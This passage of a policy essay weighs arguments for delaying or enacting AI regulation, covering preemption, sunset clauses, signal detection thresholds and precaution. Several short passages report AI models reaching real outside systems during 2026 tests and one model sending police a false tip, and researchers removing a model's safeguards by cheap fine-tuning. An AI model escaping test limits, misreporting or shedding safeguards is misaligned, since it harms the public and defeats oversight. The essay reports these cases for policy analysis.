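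The largest figure in the debate is a 2022 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that advocates pro-innovation policy. It estimated that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion falling on small businesses. ICLE cites this estimate and says the cost of premature regulation "is not speculative." But only three states had passed comprehensive privacy laws when the estimate was published, so most of the sum depends on laws that did not yet exist. The estimate also measures the cost of inconsistent rules rather than premature ones.

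### How long rules last, and what existing law covers

Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte as evidence that rules persist. It found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. But a rule may go unamended because it still works, so we can't infer from the figure how many bad rules survive. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* gives a more specific example, an earlier California law that led to long legal battles and made it harder to build housing.

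Recent technology rules have been easier to change. Italy's block lasted four weeks. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, before companies had to comply with it. Legislators can also plan for mistakes by adding a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless they renew it. ICLE itself recommends such clauses for AI rules. If sunset clauses work, they weaken the case for having no rule at all. Delaying a law can still cost companies money, because they may prepare for requirements that later change.

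ICLE's best evidence of persistence comes from much older rules. US vehicle safety standards assume a human driver and even require a foot-operated brake. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months to begin seeking public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without a decision. Medical device rules cause similar trouble because manufacturers are supposed to get approval for a fixed design, while diagnostic software may improve with use.

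These examples support ICLE's claim that rules are slow to change, but they count against relying on existing law while legislators wait. Some existing rules that weren't written with AI in mind block useful products. Even Italy's action against ChatGPT enforced GDPR, a general privacy law.

ICLE's argument is stronger for broad standards such as the bans on deception and discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission used its ordinary powers against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle claims that its software rejected older job applicants. Manne explains that such standards remain useful as technology changes because they describe the kind of conduct courts should look for without specifying the technology, and judges can refine them from case to case.

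Existing laws protect people only if someone enforces them. ICLE also relies on a case about tenant-screening software whose use of credit history disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. That case depended on disparate-impact law, which covers practices with discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. In April 2025, an executive order made enforcing that law a low priority for federal agencies. Liability after the fact is also little help if the person responsible can't pay for the damage. Ball gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to start a pandemic, and he thinks AI companies have some responsibility to prevent such misuse.

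### The commercial spaceflight precedent

ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a model for waiting. In that law, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping to create an industry that now has reusable rockets and private lunar landers. It also says the FAA has enough flight data to write good rules.

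The FAA still cannot write those rules. The original ban was due to last eight years. Congress extended it in 2012 and again in 2015, which produced the 2023 expiry date that ICLE gives. In 2024, Congress extended it to January 2028. Path dependence can evidently preserve a decision not to regulate as well as a decision to regulate. An industry that grew up without rules has reason to lobby against them, and legislators can keep deciding that they need more evidence.

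The law was also narrower than ICLE's comparison requires. It suspended rules that protected passengers, who had agreed to take the risk, while the FAA kept its power to license launches and protect the public on the ground. A similar AI policy would let informed users take risks but still require developers to get permission before putting anyone else at risk. The ban on passenger safety rules can explain little of the industry's success, because lunar landers and most reusable rockets carry no passengers.

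### Delaying rules or delaying deployment

Option value can favour delaying a technology as easily as delaying a rule. Suppose a new use of AI has a 50% chance of being harmful, and everyone will know after a year whether it is. Society loses 10 units a year if it restricts a harmless technology or leaves a harmful one unrestricted. The table gives the expected loss over two years.

| | Regulate now | Wait a year |
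|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule, reversible harm | 10 | 5 |
| Repealable rule, reversible harm | 5 | 5 |
| Repealable rule, permanent harm | 5 | 10 |
| Permanent rule, permanent harm | 10 | 10 |

If a permanent rule has a 50% chance of wasting 10 units in each of two years, its expected loss is 10. If waiting has a 50% chance of allowing 10 units of harm for one year, its expected loss is 5. ICLE's case for waiting follows this reasoning, and it depends on the rule being harder to undo than the harm. If legislators can repeal the rule but nobody can stop the harm once it starts, regulating first has the lower expected loss.

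The figures in the table also depend on people learning the truth whether or not they use the technology. If they can learn it only through use, they will be just as uncertain in the second year of a restriction as in the first. The expected loss from a repealable restriction then rises from 5 to 10. That makes deployment the better choice if the harm is reversible, while the two options have equal expected losses if it is permanent.

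Two economic models disagree largely because of this assumption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the risk of misuse over time, and that firms cannot always abandon a technology once they depend on it. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage from misuse is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the harm.

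Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real-world use. This assumption generally favours faster adoption because problems then come to light sooner, and the case is stronger if people can reverse adoption later.

The better model probably depends on the harm. Ball points out that few people could have predicted Uber from the first iPhone, and social effects of that kind may become visible only after millions of people use a product. Developers can find other dangers by testing an AI system before they release it, so a short delay does produce information about those dangers. Some rules also produce information. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need, so legislators can sometimes act and learn at the same time.

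### Federal preemption

In the United States, the argument for waiting is now mainly about state laws. ICLE reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. It wants Congress to preempt state laws on how companies design, train and test AI models, while leaving states free to enforce general laws against fraud and discrimination. ICLE argues that developers can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state effectively regulates the whole country.

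That is a real drawback, but federal preemption of state laws would also limit future options. Differences among state rules provide evidence about which rules work, as they did for resale price maintenance, and preemption would end those experiments. It might also outlast its purpose, as the spaceflight moratorium may have done. Ball supports preemption for a narrower reason. He is much more worried about state laws that protect occupations from AI than about safety laws such as SB 53.

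In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft preemption legislation, but an executive order can't displace state law by itself. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which also covers large AI developers, applies from 1 January 2027.

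## When AI harms would not correct themselves

Easterbrook expected new competitors to erode a monopoly that courts had wrongly excused, since they can profit by offering its customers a better deal. But many people whom AI could harm are not customers of the company responsible. Someone tricked by a cloned voice never bought the cloning software, so no rival can win that person's business by selling a safer version.

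Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this distinction into an economic model. Buyers pay less for a product that they expect to harm them, but they ignore the harm it does to others. Suppose an AI product is worth $10 to each user, but each user's use causes $2 of harm to that user and $12 of harm to other people. Users will pay up to $8 for it, although society loses $4 on every sale. A competitor that paid to remove the $12 harm would have higher costs and no more customers. Competition may even increase the harm. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, cites research on technology races in which developers neglect safety to improve their chances of winning.

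Later competitors also can't undo some harms. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment with a Meta language model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. Researchers at MIT spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But once people have copied a model, its developer can't recall the copies, and they remain usable even after a competitor releases a better model.

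### Customers, courts, insurers and legislators

Competition is only one way to correct a harm. The table sorts some AI harms by who could correct them.

| Who could correct it | Example | What correction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A coding assistant introduces bugs | Users notice the bugs and can switch |
| Courts | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | The victim can trace the harm to a company that can pay |
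| Insurers | An AI agent deletes a client's records | Insurers can estimate the risk and charge careless firms more |
| Legislators | Criminals use cloned voices for fraud | A new law arrives before most of the damage |
| Nobody | Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | Only prevention would work |

Courts can correct fewer AI harms than the table may suggest. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI harms are often hard to trace to a particular wrongdoer, and that penalties may be too small to deter. Guerreiro and colleagues add that even if courts make developers pay for all the damage, a developer who underestimates the risk may still release a harmful product. Suppose a product would earn $5 million and might do $100 million of damage. A developer who puts the chance of damage at 1% expects to pay $1 million and releases the product. If the true chance is 10%, the expected damage is $10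 million and the release is a mistake. An insurer with a more realistic estimate could discourage the release by charging a higher premium, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that AI models had entered real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's September assessment of its own cases, the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Fortune reported a separate case in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which the company took two months to detect and report. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

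These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose track of what their models are doing and can change their practices once they find out. They are weak evidence about catastrophe, because none of them was catastrophic, and we can't tell from them how many other incidents went unnoticed or whether a much larger failure would leave time to respond.

### How strong the evidence must be

Regulators often have to decide about a technology while the evidence is still mixed. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable signals, to work out how strong the evidence must be. The basic threshold for intervention concerns the probability of harm after all the evidence is in. Kaivanto's version separates what the regulator believed beforehand from what a new test adds. The regulator should intervene when

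P(evidence if harmful) / P(evidence if harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [C_FP / C_FN].

The left side is the evidence ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits a harmful technology than a harmless one. The right side is the prior odds that the technology is harmless, multiplied by the ratio of the two error costs, each measured against the cost of the correct decision.

Suppose the regulator initially thinks a technology has a 5% chance of being harmful, so the odds that it is harmless are 19 to 1. If allowing a harmful technology is as bad as restricting a harmless one, the regulator should intervene only on evidence that is more than 19 times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is harmless. If allowing a harmful technology is 100 times as bad, the required ratio falls to 19/100, or 0.19. The regulator should then intervene even after a mildly reassuring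 test result, such as one that is three times as likely if the technology is harmless (a ratio of 0.33).

A better test can reduce both kinds of error. Kaivanto measures the quality of a test by the gap between its average results for harmful and harmless technologies, divided by the spread of the results. If the results follow bell curves of equal width, a regulator using the 0.19 threshold would make these decisions:

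| Quality of the test | Harmless technologies restricted | Harmful technologies restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 17% | 98% |

With the worst test, the regulator restricts nearly everything whatever the result, so waiting for the result is pointless. Kaivanto calls this a red light. When needless restrictions are by far the worse error, a poor test can instead lead to a green light, where almost no result would justify intervention. Between the two is an amber zone, where the result could change the decision and the best policy is to "wait and monitor".

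If people do not trust the test at all, the amber zone disappears. Those who worry most about missed harms want to stop the technology, those who worry most about lost benefits want to release it, and neither side changes its mind in response to new results. Kaivanto suggests this is how debates about AI become polarised.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial that limits how many people can use a product and for how long. The limits cap the damage a harmful product can do, which keeps the decision in the amber zone while the regulator learns. Kaivanto thinks this can work for a product with a known purpose, because the regulator can list its uses and estimate the cost of each error. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, which include criminal ones. People can also run some of these models on their own computers and carry them across borders. The limits can also fail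 in practice, as in the 2026 incidents, when a configuration mistake turned a supposedly closed test into a live one.

Kaivanto's objection is weaker against tests for particular dangers. A regulator who can't estimate the cost of every possible use can still test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

### The case for precaution against catastrophe

If a missed harm could be millions of times worse than a needless rule, regulators following the formula should act on very little evidence. Arbel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using probabilities, because they doubt that anyone can estimate them for advanced AI. They recommend maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome without regulation is human extinction and the worst outcome with it is slower progress, maximin favours regulation. They want regulators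 to review AI systems before release, and they suggest a licensing system that could require approval even before development.

Arbel and colleagues rely on warnings from hundreds of AI experts, and such warnings have since become more urgent. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that uncertainty about extreme risks is itself a reason for precaution. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both Turing Award winners, have dismissed such fears as overblown. The warnings are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they do not establish how likely it is.

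Maximin also gives no clear answer if both policies could end in catastrophe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would probably continue their research if democracies stopped. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. They anticipate the objection that an exemption would be little use if there hadn't been time to develop the technology, and answer that a small gain in preparedness can't justify having no rules at all. That is a fair defence of some regulation, but it doesn't show how strict the rules should be.

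### Pascal's mugging and the cost of delay

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but a large enough reward, multiplied by its tiny probability, is still worth more than your wallet, so by that calculation you should pay. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel accuses some advocates of AI regulation of reasoning the same way, by treating any cost as acceptable if it reduces even the most remote chance of human extinction. Broughel would instead ask them to show that the danger exists and that their proposal would reduce it.

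Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, observes that people who dismiss AI risk may think it is negligible, or may think we should ignore it even if it isn't. The Pascal's mugging objection supports ignoring only extremely small probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people who work on AI safety give probabilities such as 10%, 20% or 50% for human extinction within a decade. Its author would guess about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people reason about odds like these all the time.

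But a defender of an AI law has to estimate how much the law would reduce the risk of extinction, rather than just how likely extinction is. Thornley (2026), in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, imagines a stranger who says that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to hell, and who offers to prevent it in return for your wallet. You should refuse even though the danger has a probability of 50%, because paying is so unlikely to make a difference.

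That reduction need not be large. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that we routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. If a law cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. The case for such a law therefore doesn't depend on the tiny chance of a future with septillions of people, which a commenter on the red-hair essay called the Pascalian element.

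The benefits lost through delay have to be counted in the same way. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, leading to many deaths in poor countries. Arbel and colleagues say that later generations can always choose to speed up, but that doesn't help people who die in the meantime. Even if delaying AI by a year caused a million deaths by slowing medical progress, the delay would save more lives than it lost, provided it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000.

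Broughel's better argument is that a restriction might not reduce the risk at all. A pause could hold back careful developers while hostile states and criminals carried on. He also argues that the default should be resilience, his term for relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with dangers, because it is the best strategy in four of his eight scenarios for highly capable AI. But in those four, such AI is impossible, harmless, or something policy can't make safe, so prevention could hardly be the best strategy in any of them. Counting scenarios also doesn't show how likely each one is.

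Broughel accepts the strictest oversight when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and he would restrict software likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. His disagreement with Arbel and colleagues is therefore mostly about how much evidence the government needs before it acts, and whether it should regulate AI as a whole.

### Targeting dangerous capabilities

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, wants policymakers to focus on the specific AI capabilities that criminals could misuse. He suggests that AI providers might monitor for unusual activity and, much as banks do, check the identity of customers who want access to the most sensitive capabilities. He also wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible, so that companies and individuals can detect attacks themselves. A general system of oversight could slow that spread.

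This approach would spare most AI products from regulation, which limits the harm from false positives. But identity checks work only while the provider controls access, so they would not have stopped the MIT researchers, who could modify their own copy of Meta's model. Targeting a capability also requires knowing that the model has it. Arbel and colleagues note that AI systems often surprise their developers, citing ChatGPT, which could play chess well although OpenAI had trained it as a language model. Regulators may need to test models broadly to find the narrow targets Stout has in mind.

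Defensive AI is most promising for software. Winter and Bullock report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Defenders can repair these flaws if they learn of them first, which may require the developer to delay public release. Defence is harder against a new pathogen, because detecting it quickly does not produce or deliver a vaccine. Stout's proposals also mainly address misuse, but nobody had asked the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents to attack a real target.

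### Rules that cost little if they prove unnecessary

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first either approves an AI product or requires a trial of a chosen size, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the product. A harmless product loses only the extra sales it would have made during the trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal problems but exposes more people to them. If a trial with a million users is certain to be informative, then in the simplest version of the model, a trial with 250,000 users has a 25% chance of being informative. That chance might be 50% if small trials are more revealing.

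The model assumes that the developer can withdraw the product completely after the trial, which is reasonable for a service the developer runs but not for an AI model that people have downloaded. It also assumes that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm to others. If the regulator misjudges the risk instead, the second stage can produce a lasting false positive.

Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet imposing strict rules, a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments would hire experts, test advanced models, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report on risks. These measures can place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They argue that governments should start now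 because building the necessary expertise takes years.

They are much less careful about public money, and would spend "an almost unlimited amount" of it. They think even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. That chance is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascalian arguments, but Broughel's demand for evidence still applies, because money spent on a useless measure can't be spent on a better one.

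In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch also favours procedural safeguards, such as requiring developers to document how they test and improve their systems. He thinks these requirements cost little compared with their benefits, partly because they make existing law work better. A person who suspects that an AI system discriminated against them often can't prove it, because the company has all the information. Herbosch therefore argues that doing nothing is not neutral, because it leaves people with legal rights they can't easily use.

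A cheap rule may also prevent little harm. Suppose a disclosure rule costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if a technology turned out to be dangerous, while a licensing rule costs $50 million and would prevent $500 million. Disclosure is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds 5% (1/20), and licensing if it exceeds 10% (50/500). At 7%, only disclosure is worthwhile. At 20%, disclosure has an expected net benefit of $3 million and licensing one of $50 million, so a government that stopped at disclosure would give up most of the gain.

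Recent state laws mostly take the cheaper approach. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and give them 72 hours. Herbosch thinks both laws strike a good balance between safety and innovation. Winter and Bullock note that the laws require documents similar to those the companies already published voluntarily, which keeps the cost low but limits what the laws add. A reporting deadline also can't help until the developer has noticed the incident.

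Illinois has gone further with a law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An audit can reveal whether a company follows its published plan, which disclosure alone can't do. Audits also cost more than disclosure. Stout, who compares private verifiers to credit-rating agencies, warns that they may be reluctant to criticise the companies that pay them.

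Critics of light rules worry that the rules will become heavier over time. Broughel observes that governments tend to add new rules without repealing old ones, and that large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Winter and Bullock themselves describe audits as the next step after disclosure. They concede that regulators with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and they rely on elected politicians to prevent this. They also point out that their proposals mostly give the government information and staff, with little power to stop a product.

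New York's revenue threshold partly addresses the worry about incumbents, because the largest companies bear the direct cost and most start-ups bear none. But a fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions without waiting for new legislation. That power would also let the agency extend the rules to smaller companies.
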